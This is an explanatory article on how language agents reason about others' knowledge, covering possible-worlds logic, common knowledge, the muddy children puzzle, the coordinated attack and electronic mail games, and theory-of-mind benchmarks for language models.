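# How language agents reason about what other agents know

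## Private, shared and common knowledge

A language agent is a language model that acts over several steps by sending messages, using tools or making moves. When agents negotiate, divide up a task or talk, they often start with different relevant information, which economists call asymmetric information. Each agent then has to work out what the others know before it can sensibly decide what to tell them, ask them or keep to itself. This takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and aims to others and to make predictions or act on that basis.

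Distinguishing private, shared and common knowledge matters a good deal in mixed-motive games, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller both want a deal but prefer different prices, so each has some reason to share information and some reason to withhold it. An agent in this position might mistake its own information for shared knowledge, reveal a private fact, or misjudge what the other side believes about its beliefs. Philosophers and logicians developed most of the vocabulary for these distinctions from the late 1960s on, and computer scientists later adapted it to networks of machines.

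### What an agent's context contains

A language agent can draw only on what its model learned in training and on its context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for Claude developers, compares the context to a working memory. Each new message is added to the text already there. When an agent uses tools, its context also includes standing instructions, tool descriptions, outside data and notes that the agent wrote earlier and reloads, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*.

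Suppose two agents bargain over a used van. The buyer has told her agent to pay no more than $9,000, and that instruction is in the agent's context from the first turn. The seller's agent has its own instructions and the van's repair history. Every message between the two agents enters both contexts, but the price limit and the repair history each stay in one agent's context unless that agent includes them in a message.

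Agents can end up with different information even when nobody is keeping a secret. A main agent often hands parts of a job to sub-agents, which begin with clean contexts. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may go through tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and send back a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Only the sub-agent has the information that the summary leaves out. An agent can also lose information it once had, because developers let long-running agents summarise their own conversation and start afresh from the summary. Using the same model for both agents does not close the gap, because what they learned in training does not include details of the current task, such as a particular buyer's price limit.

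### Knowing, in terms of possible worlds

Logicians define knowledge in terms of possible worlds, the states of affairs that an agent cannot rule out. An agent knows whatever is true in all of them. The textbook chapter *A Model for Knowledge* gives the example of someone walking through a sunny San Francisco without any news of London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every world she considers possible, so she knows it is sunny there. It is raining in London in only some of those worlds, so she does not know whether it is raining there.

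Write Kᵢφ for "agent i knows φ", and s ∼ᵢ t for "agent i has the same information in worlds s and t". The definition is then:

Kᵢφ is true in world s if and only if φ is true in every world t with s ∼ᵢ t.

Agent i knows φ if φ holds in every world that agent i cannot tell apart from the actual one. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) defines "the same information" in a way that suits language agents well. At any moment, each agent is in a local state, which encodes the information it has, and it cannot tell two situations apart if its local state is the same in both. For a language agent, the natural choice of local state is its context. Before the first message about the van, the seller's agent would have the same context whether the buyer's limit were $8,000 or $10,000, so it does not know the limit. But it can learn something about the limit without being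 told what it is. Once the buyer's agent offers $8,700, a seller's agent that trusts it to obey its instructions can rule out every limit below that.

Two features of the definition need care when the agents are language models. First, knowledge must be true, because the actual world is always among the worlds an agent considers possible. A false idea about what another agent knows is therefore only a belief. Second, an agent "knows" everything that follows from its information. *A Model for Knowledge* acknowledges that this assumes reasoners who work out every consequence of what they have. A language agent may have all the premises in its context and still miss the conclusion, yet by the definition it knows the conclusion. This is awkward but useful, because an agent that lacks a fact needs a different remedy from one that has the fact and fails to use it.

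### From one agent to a group

A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone in the group knows it. For agents 1 to n:

Eφ = K₁φ ∧ K₂φ ∧ … ∧ Kₙφ

In words, agent 1 knows φ, agent 2 knows φ, and so on through the group. This leaves open what the members think about one another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each may suppose that she is the only one who knows. Then a student says it aloud. Now everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The fact has become common knowledge:

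Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

Here E²φ stands for E(Eφ), "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and each higher power adds one more "everyone knows that".

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arrange these states in a hierarchy with common knowledge at the top. Near the bottom is distributed knowledge, which is what someone would know if they knew everything that each member of the group knows. If one agent has the van's mileage and another has a table of prices by mileage, the pair has distributed knowledge of the going price although neither agent knows it. The levels become equivalent when all the machines work from a single shared memory, because whatever one of them knows is then common knowledge. Language agents would be in that position if they all read one transcript and had no other information. If one of them also received a private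 instruction, the levels would again be distinct. When messages can get lost, agents may reach successively higher levels without ever reaching common knowledge, as the coordinated attack problem shows.

### Counting orders of belief

First-order reasoning concerns what another agent believes about the world, for example that the seller thinks the van is worth $9,500. Second-order reasoning concerns what another agent believes about someone's belief, for example that the seller thinks the buyer thinks it is worth $8,000. Reasoning of the second order or above is called higher-order. The reasoner's own thinking is not counted as an order.

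Researchers do not all count this way, so the same number can refer to different tasks. In *OmniToM* (2026), order 0 covers facts of the story, order 1 covers a character's beliefs about those facts, and beliefs about beliefs start at order 2, as above. *HI-TOM* (2023), a set of test stories, also matches this count if a search is taken to imply a belief. Its sample third-order question is where Anne thinks that Sally thinks that Isabella looks for the milk. But Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, count the mental state of the person or model under test as the first order. "I think you believe that she knows" is third-order for them and second-order on the count above, so readers need to subtract one from their figures to compare them. Conversion is easy to get wrong. Street and colleagues equate another team's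 five levels, orders 0 to 4, with four of their own, orders 2 to 5.

Even a consistent count of layers can mislead, because a question with many layers may be easy. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four people who all watch someone move a cake, each aware that the others are watching. A question about what the first thinks the second thinks the third thinks the fourth thinks has four layers, but a single event answers it. The paper therefore counts how many separate events it takes to settle the successive layers. Of the 120 fourth-order questions in *HI-TOM*, only three needed four events, and 89 needed one or two. A high score on fourth-order questions is weak evidence of fourth-order reasoning unless someone has checked how many events the questions need.

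### Three children, two of them muddy

The muddy children puzzle is the standard demonstration that what a group can work out depends on whether a fact is common knowledge or only mutual knowledge.

Alice, Bob and Carol have been playing outside. Alice and Bob have mud on their foreheads and Carol does not. Each child sees the other two foreheads but not his or her own. Their father tells them, all together, that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. He then asks repeatedly whether any of them knows if his or her own forehead is muddy, and they answer at the same time. The children are truthful and reason perfectly, and all of this is common knowledge among them.

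He, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace this case world by world in *Grounded Continuation*. Each world in the table is written as three digits, for Alice, Bob and Carol in that order, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean, so the actual world is 110.

| Moment | Worlds left | Alice cannot rule out | Bob cannot rule out | Carol cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | 8: 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
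| After his announcement | 7: all but 000 | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| After a round in which nobody knows | 4: 110, 101, 011, 111 | 110 | 110 | 110, 111 |
| After a round in which Alice and Bob know | 1: 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

The announcement rules out 000. In the first round, all three children say that they do not know. A lone muddy child would have seen two clean faces and known from the announcement that she was muddy, so 100, 010 and 001 are ruled out too. Alice had considered 110 and 010 possible, and now only 110 is left. Bob had considered 110 and 100 possible, so he also knows that the world is 110. At the second question, Alice and Bob say that they know. Carol still cannot tell 110 from 111, but in 111 every child would see two muddy faces and none could know yet. She therefore learns from Alice's and Bob's answers that she is clean.

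The sequence 8, 7, 4, 1 depends on the children answering simultaneously. He et al. write the rounds out as a conversation and, in the last round, let Carol use what the other two say in that same round. If the children could do that in the first round, Alice's "I don't know" would already rule out 100, and Bob would know his own state before he answered.

In the second row of the table, the father's announcement removed a world, yet no child's own list became shorter. Every child already knew m, "at least one forehead is muddy", because Alice could see Bob's mud, Bob could see Alice's, and Carol could see both. Em was therefore true from the start, but E²m was false, because Alice did not know that Bob knew m. She could not rule out 010, and in that world Bob would see two clean faces and could not rule out 000. The announcement only made m common knowledge, which removed 000 from the lists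 that the children had to attribute to one another.

Without the announcement, even a lone muddy child would answer "I don't know", having no reason to exclude 000, so the children would learn nothing from such answers, however many rounds they played. Halpern and Moses prove this for any number of children. They also point out that the father would have achieved nothing by telling each child privately, unnoticed by the others. The parallel with language agents is fairly direct. An operator who copies the same fact into each agent's private instructions produces mutual knowledge. To get closer to common knowledge, the operator has to put the fact in a channel that all the agents read and that they all know the others read.

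The children's inferences also depend on trust in one another's reasoning. If Alice suspected that Bob was slow, she might attribute his "I don't know" to that and learn nothing about her own forehead. Changing who can see whom, as in puzzles with partial views, also changes the starting worlds.

### Three errors about one price limit

In the van negotiation, the buyer's agent knows its $9,000 limit and the seller's agent does not. The buyer's agent can make at least three kinds of mistake.

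The buyer's agent may hold a false first-order belief that the seller's agent knows the buyer's limit, because it has attributed its own information to the other side. This mistake need not lead the buyer's agent to disclose the limit. But the agent may see no point in opening low, and it may interpret a coincidental asking price of $8,950 as a deliberate move based on knowledge of the limit.

The buyer's agent may instead know that the limit is private and reveal it anyway, perhaps because the seller's agent asked politely and the model tends to answer questions. In this case, the buyer's agent is right about what the seller knows, and its mistake is in choosing what to write.

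A buyer's agent may also misjudge a second-order belief, which is what the seller's agent thinks the buyer's agent knows. A seller's agent can be sure that the buyer's agent has a definite price limit without knowing the figure, just as a person can know that a friend in London knows whether it is raining there. If the buyer's agent then writes that its owner never named a limit and that it would have to ask her before going above $8,000, the bluff fails, because it works only on a seller who thinks the buyer's agent does not know its limit. The buyer's agent is right that the seller does not know the figure, but wrong to assume that the seller doubts there is one.

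Suppose an auditor finds a message in which the buyer's agent tells the seller's agent that it cannot go above $9,000. The message alone does not show which error the agent made. It may have mistaken the limit for shared knowledge and mentioned it in passing. It may have known the limit was private and disclosed it anyway to be helpful. It may have wrongly believed that the seller thought it had no limit, and stated the figure to correct that impression. Or it may have repeated the number because it was in the context, without reasoning about the seller at all. If the buyer left such decisions to her agent, the disclosure may not be an error, since naming a ceiling is sometimes a sensible way to end the haggling.

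An experimenter needs more than the message to tell these cases apart. One option is a belief probe, a direct question about who knows or can perceive what, asked separately from the task. The timing of the probe matters a great deal because once the message has arrived, the seller's agent does know the limit, and the buyer's agent can correctly say so whatever it believed beforehand. A log without any leak is also weak evidence, since the agent whose bluff failed disclosed nothing.

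### The curse of knowledge in people

Humans also tend to treat their own knowledge as shared. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when reasoning about, or speaking for, someone who knows less. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) introduced the name in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, in response to economists' assumption that better-informed traders can accurately anticipate the judgments of less-informed ones. They had 51 students forecast the 1980 earnings of eight companies from reports on earlier years. Other students saw the same reports with the true 1980 figure filled in, and earned money for guessing the first group's average forecast. Their guesses shifted towards the true figure, although it was useless for predicting that average.

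Camerer and colleagues measured the pull with an index w:

guess about the others' forecast = w × true figure + (1 − w) × the others' actual forecast

The weight w measures how much private information affects an informed person's guess about what uninformed people forecast. It ranges from 0, when the informed person ignores the information, to 1, when they act as though everybody had it. If uninformed students forecast $3 a share and the truth was $4, an informed person who guesses that the students forecast $3.50 has a w of 0.5. Informed people guessing on their own showed a positive bias, and telling them the right answer after each guess did not reduce it. Trading in an experimental market cut the bias by about half.

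The effect can be much smaller in other tasks. In a 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom, adults read about Vicki, who leaves her violin in a blue container. While she is out, her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers. Readers who knew that the violin was now in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look there first at 34% on average, compared with 23% for readers who knew only that her sister had moved it. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven larger versions of the experiment. Their combined estimate of the effect was 0.20 standard deviations, less than half of the original 0.47, and they doubt that a bias of that size has much effect on how people take others' perspectives in everyday life.

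## What the coordinated attack theorem proves about agents

Agents can fail to act together even when none of them overestimates what the others know. If messages can get lost, the agents may never reach the common knowledge that joint action requires. The standard illustration is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978.

Two divisions of an army occupy hilltops above a valley where the enemy is waiting. If both attack at the same moment they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured. On this night he happens to get through every time. How long will the generals need to arrange an attack?

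Halpern and Moses show that the two generals can never coordinate their attack if their messages might be lost. Suppose General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it, and A will not attack while the message may have been lost. So B sends an acknowledgement. Once it arrives, A knows that B knows. But B cannot tell whether it arrived, and B knows that A would not attack without it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, which puts A in the position that B was just in. Each message that arrives adds another level of knowledge about what the other general knows, but its sender cannot tell that it arrived.

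### Why no protocol works

A short argument covers every messaging scheme, including ones cleverer than this exchange of receipts. Suppose a scheme guarantees that nobody ever attacks alone, and that it sometimes leads to an attack. Then there is a smallest number of delivered messages that is enough for the generals to attack. This number cannot be zero, because B would not have heard of any plan. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it had been lost. Since the scheme never lets him attack alone, the other general would have to attack too. One message fewer would then have been enough, which contradicts the number being the smallest.

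Halpern and Moses explain the failure by splitting it into two results. One is that under a correct protocol, the generals attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. A protocol here is a fixed rule that determines what each general does from what he has seen and the time on his clock. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose both generals are attacking. In any other situation where A has seen the same things, A follows the same rule and attacks there too.
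2. Because the protocol is correct, B also attacks in all of those situations.
3. "Both are attacking" is therefore true in every world that A cannot tell apart from the actual one, so A knows it. The same goes for B.
4. Whenever both attack, then, both know that both attack. This holds in every situation that the protocol allows, so they also know that they both know it, and so on without end.

Messages that may get lost cannot create common knowledge. When a fact is common knowledge, every member of the group knows that it is. So if one general has seen exactly the same things in two situations, the fact is common knowledge in both or in neither. If every message arrives one night, removing the last delivery makes no difference to what its sender sees, so it doesn't change what is common knowledge. The same argument applies to each earlier delivery in turn, so whatever was common knowledge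 that night must also be common knowledge on a night when no messages arrive. Some facts can meet this condition, such as the time on a shared clock. But the generals do not attack when no messages arrive, so their attack cannot be common knowledge on any night, and under a correct protocol they never attack.

### What the theorem assumes

Most of the assumptions are in the story, and some matter more than others.

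| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| Both divisions attack at the same moment | Nothing, if messages can still get lost: no protocol can guarantee even that the other division attacks eventually |
| A lone attack must never happen | A protocol can make lone attacks rare if messages usually arrive |
| Without any messages, nobody attacks | A standing order to attack at dawn solves the problem |
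| Any message may fail to arrive, and so may all later ones | Guaranteed delivery within a known time, with time stamps and a shared clock, makes common knowledge possible |
| Each general follows a deterministic rule | Nothing: Halpern and Moses say that the results extend to randomised rules |

The definition of knowledge also assumes that the generals reason perfectly, but the impossibility does not depend on how well they reason. The proof compares only what they have seen and what they do, so it applies equally to two simple machines.

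Common knowledge has infinitely many levels, but that is not what prevents the generals from reaching it. With enough deliveries they can reach any finite level, and a finite level is enough in the muddy children puzzle. Fagin and colleagues point out that for agents with a limited number of possible internal states, common knowledge is equivalent to some large finite number of levels. Messages that may get lost still cannot produce it, so a finite context window does not get around the theorem.

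The coordinated attack problem contains no payoffs or probabilities. In *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, Halpern (2018) defends this omission because the generals are on the same team and play against nature, and because engineers often have no good estimate of how likely a message is to get lost, for example when a network is congested. Leaving out payoffs and probabilities is reasonable for someone designing a database, but less helpful for someone who has a rough idea of the failure rate and would accept an occasional mishap.

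### The electronic mail game

The problem seems to disappear if the generals can accept some chance of failure. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) shows that one message is enough if the generals can be trusted to follow orders. The general who knows that the enemy is vulnerable sends the message and attacks, and the other attacks if the message arrives. This almost always works on a reliable channel.

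The problem returns when each general decides for himself. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who face one of two games, and only one of them knows which. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) works through it with convenient numbers that fit the generals' story. A coin toss decides whether the enemy is prepared, and only the sender sees the result. Each general gets a payoff of 1 from a joint attack on an unprepared enemy, −2 from attacking alone or attacking a prepared enemy, and 0 from staying out. The sender's computer sends a message if and only if the enemy is unprepared, and each message is lost with probability 0.1.

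Suppose first that the receiver's computer sends no acknowledgement, and that the receiver attacks if the message arrives. The sender then expects

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7

from attacking, which is better than staying out. A receiver who gets the message knows that the enemy is unprepared and that the sender is attacking, so she attacks as well. Neither has a reason to deviate, and they attack together nine times out of ten when the enemy is unprepared.

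Now suppose both computers automatically acknowledge every message, including acknowledgements, until one gets lost. On average nine messages arrive before that happens, so the generals usually end up much better informed than before, but neither ever attacks.

Consider a sender who has sent the first message and received nothing back. Either the message got lost, which has probability 0.1, or it arrived and the acknowledgement got lost, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that the message never arrived is

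0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09) = 1 / (2 − 0.1) ≈ 0.53.

A receiver without a message stays out, because the enemy is probably prepared. So even if the receiver would certainly attack after getting the message, the sender expects at most 0.47 − 2 × 0.53 ≈ −0.58 from attacking, and stays out as well. The receiver can work this out, and the reasoning spreads:

| Who is deciding | What may have happened | Chance that the partner stays out is at least | Most that attacking can pay |
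|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver, no message | The enemy is prepared, or the first message got lost | 10/11 | −19/11 |
| Sender, no acknowledgement | The first message got lost, or the acknowledgement did | 10/19 | −11/19 |
| Receiver, one message and then silence | Her acknowledgement got lost, or the sender's reply did | 10/19 | −11/19 |
| Sender, one acknowledgement and then silence | His second message got lost, or the receiver's reply did | 10/19 | −11/19 |

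In every row after the first, the partner is more likely than not to be in the position of the row above, where staying out is best. The same calculation applies after a hundred messages. A more reliable channel does not help either, because with a loss rate of ε the probability that the partner is in that position is 1/(2 − ε), which is above one half however small ε is.

The confirmations do harm because they make the sender's belief depend on whether he receives one, and the receiver cannot tell whether he has. Without confirmations, the sender always thinks there is a 90% chance that his message arrived. With them, he is certain it arrived if he receives one, and thinks it probably did not if he hears nothing. The unravelling also requires a large enough penalty for attacking alone. If the penalty were 0.5 instead of 2, the sender would still expect to gain by attacking after a silence,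 and the unravelling would not start.

Morris and Shin identify two further conditions: the generals must be unable to commit themselves in advance, and their interests must differ. Their interests differ here because a general who stays out loses nothing when the other attacks alone. If he also lost 2 in that case, each general would be willing to attack as long as he thought the other would attack with probability at least 2/5. If the enemy is prepared with probability δ, the changed game has an equilibrium in which the generals attack together with probability at least 1 − 3δ, whatever the communication system. For δ = 0.05, that is at least 85%. The electronic mail game is therefore a problem of mixed motives, whereas the coordinated attack theorem holds even for generals who want exactly the same thing.

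The result is fairly robust. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, extends it to more realistic message timing and to more than two players. But the result depends on who informs whom. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate with at most mutual knowledge if messages fail rarely enough.

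### Common p-belief

Generals with automatic acknowledgements may have a hundred levels of "A knows that B knows", while generals with a single message have hardly any, yet only the single message makes an attack possible. The number of levels is therefore a poor measure of how close a group is to common knowledge, at least for predicting whether its members will act.

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a better approximation to common knowledge in 1989. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p that everyone does so, and so on without end. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, contrasts this "common almost-knowledge" with the "almost-common knowledge" of the electronic mail game. Common p-belief allows some doubt at every level of belief about others' beliefs, whereas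 a long chain of acknowledgements removes all doubt for many levels but not for the levels beyond them.

The payoffs determine how large p has to be. If a joint attack has a payoff of 1 and a lone attack has a payoff of −M, attacking is worthwhile when the other general attacks with probability at least M/(M + 1), which is 2/3 when M is 2. So if it is common 2/3-belief that the enemy is unprepared, there is an equilibrium in which both attack. When the single message arrives, the receiver is certain that the enemy is unprepared, and the sender thinks there is a 90% chance that she received the message. It is then common 0.9-belief that the enemy is unprepared, which exceeds the 2/3 they need. With automatic acknowledgements, it is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, because whichever general sent the last message and got no reply thinks it more likely than not that his message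 was lost.

A high p is not always enough. Morris and Shin imagine the generals in peacetime, trying to meet somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Both prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather. One general sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with a small probability ε. Each does best to stand at the other's expected position. This makes the distance between one general's wet-weather and dry-weather spots (1 − 2ε) times the other's. Applying this rule twice shows that each distance equals (1 − 2ε)² times itself, so it must be zero. The generals therefore ignore the weather, however small ε is. Agents choosing from a continuous range of actions may thus need common knowledge in cases where agents choosing between two actions would not.

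In a large group, coordination also depends on how the agents' information overlaps. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, study agents who need to coordinate only with their neighbours in a network, and who see the private signals of everyone within a certain distance. As that distance grows, every agent becomes almost certain of the true state. On a two-dimensional grid, they can then coordinate on a risky action that pays off in the good state. On a line, they cannot if the action requires enough confidence that the neighbours will take it too. Each neighbour on the line sees only one signal that the agent does not, and uncertainty about that signal passes from neighbour to neighbour. On the grid, a neighbour sees many such signals, and their average is predictable.

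### When messages surely arrive but nobody knows when

Guaranteed delivery does not quite solve the problem. Suppose A sends B a message that arrives either at once or after one second, and carries no time stamp. A has to wait a second before knowing that B has received it. B has to wait a second after receiving it to know that A knows this, because it may have arrived at once. Every further round of "knows that" takes more time, so the message never becomes common knowledge. By the same reasoning, the father of the muddy children, strictly speaking, never makes anything common knowledge, since the children do not all take in his words at exactly the same instant.

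This conclusion is hard to believe, and there are at least two ways to avoid it. Fagin and colleagues suggest describing time in coarser units. If everything happens in rounds and the children all hear the father in the same round, his statement does become common knowledge. This is valid as long as the task does not depend on what happens within a round. A conversation in which each agent reads all new messages before its next turn can usually be described this way.

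*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) instead defines common knowledge by what each agent knows when a particular event happens to that agent, rather than by what everybody knows at a single moment, as the standard definition does. For example, the sender knows, when she sends a message, that the receiver will know its contents when he receives it. He then knows that she knew this when she sent it, and so on. If a carrier pigeon takes seven or eight hours but always arrives, its note is common knowledge in this sense. Sending and receiving must either both happen or both not happen, but they can be hours apart.

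The generals can also use the new definition to decide when to act. Suppose they want to attack at sundown and each needs an hour to prepare. At noon one of them learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. If they waited for common knowledge in the standard sense, they would miss the attack. Instead, the sender can start preparing when the emissary leaves and the receiver when the emissary arrives, and both will be ready. Gonczarowski and Moses acknowledge that the definition does not help in the electronic mail game, because a message there may never arrive.

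### How people play

People do not behave as the electronic mail game predicts. Lederman cites several experiments on closely related games in which people tended to choose the risky action after only a few messages. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012) ran several versions of the electronic mail game in the laboratory. They also tested an extension by Binmore and Samuelson in which players choose whether to send messages, or pay to communicate, and the results generally did not support it.

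Lederman thinks that people who attack are often being sensible, and that a general who still refuses after exchanging seventeen messages would find it hard to justify himself. He argues that the prediction depends on the players having common knowledge that they are rational, which real people do not have. A little doubt about each other's rationality can be enough for the prediction to fail. Suppose a receiver gets one message and then silence. She gives a 60% chance to the sender being someone who attacks after sending a message, whether or not it is acknowledged. Otherwise, she expects him to attack only if he got her acknowledgement, which has a probability of 9/19. The probability that he attacks is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 9/19 = 15/19, and her expected payoff from attacking is 7/19, or about 0.37. She is rational to attack, and so is a sender who expects to meet someone like her. Lederman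 shows that players can coordinate in this way even if they are certain of each other's rationality to any chosen finite depth.

Lederman's argument is persuasive for the electronic mail game, where everything depends on what the players expect of each other. But it does not weaken the coordinated attack theorem as a statement about protocols, because his own model of the two generals includes a possible situation in which one attacks alone, and a correct protocol must rule that out.

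### What carries over to language agents

Suppose the buyer's agent must release a deposit at the same time that the seller's agent takes the van off the market, and messages between them can get lost. If neither acts without hearing from the other, no prompt or number of confirmations can let them ever act while guaranteeing that neither acts alone. A more capable model would face the same limit, because the proof depends only on what each agent has seen.

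The theorem does not address how often agents succeed in coordinating. Suppose the buyer's agent sends one message and acts, and the seller's agent acts when it receives the message. If the channel loses one message in a thousand, the buyer's agent will act alone about once in a thousand attempts, a rate few owners would object to. Success also depends on what the agents expect of each other. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models playing coordination games agreed slightly more often when told that their partner was a copy of themselves. Only experiments can determine such rates, including experiments with unreliable reports, such as *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026).

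It also matters who instructs the agents. An operator who runs both agents can tell them to act on the first message, which resembles Morris and Shin's case of generals who follow orders. The buyer and the seller are closer to the strategic case, since each would rather the other took the risk of acting alone.

Many language agents share a transcript and lose no messages. But as with the father's announcement to the muddy children, the transcript produces common knowledge only if it is common knowledge that everyone receives it. Suppose both agents have read that the handover is at noon, but the buyer's agent thinks the seller's agent may have restarted from a summary that left this out. The time is then mutual knowledge but not common knowledge. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You Better Play 7*, created this situation for human players by showing them all the same advice on their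 monitors without making it common knowledge that everyone saw it. An operator can try to prevent this by stating in the transcript that every agent receives the whole text, including that statement. This works only if the statement is true and the agents have good reason to trust it.

When agents have common knowledge of the handover time and one still arrives at one o'clock, the theorem does not excuse the mistake, because the agent had the information and failed to use it. A refusal to act after many confirmations is harder to judge. It may be the right decision if the agent expects its partner to refuse, but a mistake if it has every reason to expect the partner to go ahead. A belief probe before the decision can help distinguish these cases.

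## Tests that ask a model what others believe

Research on theory of mind in language models began with tests of belief understanding that psychologists have given children since the early 1980s. The best-known is a false-belief test in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to her own box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. A child who answers "the box" has assumed that Sally knows what the child knows. Experimenters usually also ask where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to distinguish a child who misjudges Sally's belief from one who lost track of the story. In another version, a container holds something other than what its label says, and the child has to predict what someone who has seen only the label expects to find.

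Both versions are easy to turn into text. For ToMi, a 2019 benchmark (a fixed set of test items), researchers used a program to write more than a thousand stories like Sally's. But according to *HI-TOM*, the right answer was always one of the last two containers in the story, or one of the only two, so a model could narrow the choice without considering anyone's beliefs.

### The dispute of 2023

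In February 2023, Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 passed such tests about as well as nine-year-olds. Research assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote 40 new stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school, and then Mark moves the cat to a box. The model had to complete sentences about what was really there and what the character believed. GPT-3.5 solved 93% of the stories, while models from before 2022 solved almost none. When Kosinski shuffled the words of the cat story, GPT-3.5 solved only 11% of the scrambled versions, so it was not relying on word counts alone.

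In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took the same two stories and changed details that should change the character's belief. GPT-3.5 mostly kept giving the old answer.

| Change to the story | Probability of the old, now wrong, answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
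| Sam filled the bag and wrote the false label herself | 87% |
| John's cat is in a see-through container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argues that a few such failures should outweigh many passes. If a machine can answer 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but not 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with 99% of multiplication, because it probably memorised the easy cases. He also corrected one of his own results. He first recorded that GPT-3.5 failed a reworded version of the transparent-bag test, apparently because his prompt contained a stray double space. The corrected result was a pass, with popcorn given a probability of 58%. If an extra space can change the answer, a single prompt is poor evidence that a model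 can or cannot reason about beliefs.

Kosinski then made his test much stricter. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), each story has three controls in which the character's belief is true, for example because she looks inside the bag or a cousin tells her what's in it. The story and its controls each also have a version with the objects swapped, and a model must answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve the story. The GPT-3.5 version that had scored 93% now scored 20%. GPT-4 scored 75%, which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-olds.

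The scoring rule exaggerates the difference between these two models. If errors fell at random, a model that got each prompt right 98% of the time would get all 16 prompts right in 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 72% of the stories, while one that got each right 90% of the time would do so in only 0.90¹⁶ ≈ 19%. These estimates are rough because real errors probably cluster in the harder prompts, but a model that scores 20% could still have answered most prompts correctly. Ullman was right that GPT-3.5's passes were fragile, but GPT-4 handled most of the controls, including some that resemble his alterations.

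In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira, Levy and colleagues tested 15 models on six sets of questions. One set of 183 questions extended Kosinski's stories with true-belief versions and Ullman's alterations, and the models did worse on the altered stories. On another set, about social blunders, the best model scored lower than it would have by always giving the most common answer. Models tended to do best on the oldest tests. Shapira and colleagues suggest that researchers deliberately make newer tests harder, but older tests have also had longer to get into training data.

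Contamination of this kind is hard to rule out. Kosinski's assistants wrote his stories in August 2021, and the models' training data ended the next month, so the data is unlikely to include those exact stories, but it surely includes the Sally and Anne story. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) says researchers have mostly attributed passes on the classic tests to such familiar material. Ullman declined to publish a systematic generator of altered stories because developers could train a model on its output without teaching it anything general.

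### Who was present for what

The questions in Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, come closer to what a language agent has to keep track of. Instead of stories about marbles, they used 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey leaves to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. Kailey comes back and the conversation moves on. The model reads the text and then answers six types of question about what Linda said:

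- what breed Kailey would think the dog is, in the model's own words
- the same question with two answers to choose from
- which characters could correctly answer "What breed is Linda's dog?"
- which characters know that Linda has a golden retriever
- for each character in turn, whether he or she could answer the question about the breed
- for each character in turn, whether he or she knows that it is a golden retriever

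All six questions depend on who was there when Linda mentioned the breed. A model that has worked this out should get all of them right, so Kim and colleagues score the whole set as well as each question. Graduate students got 87.5% of whole sets right, with the free-response question left out. The best GPT-4 run, with step-by-step reasoning, got 26.6%, and the same release got 14.8% when they retested it in October. But in June, without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 had scored 90.3 out of 100 on the yes-or-no questions about who knows a stated fact.

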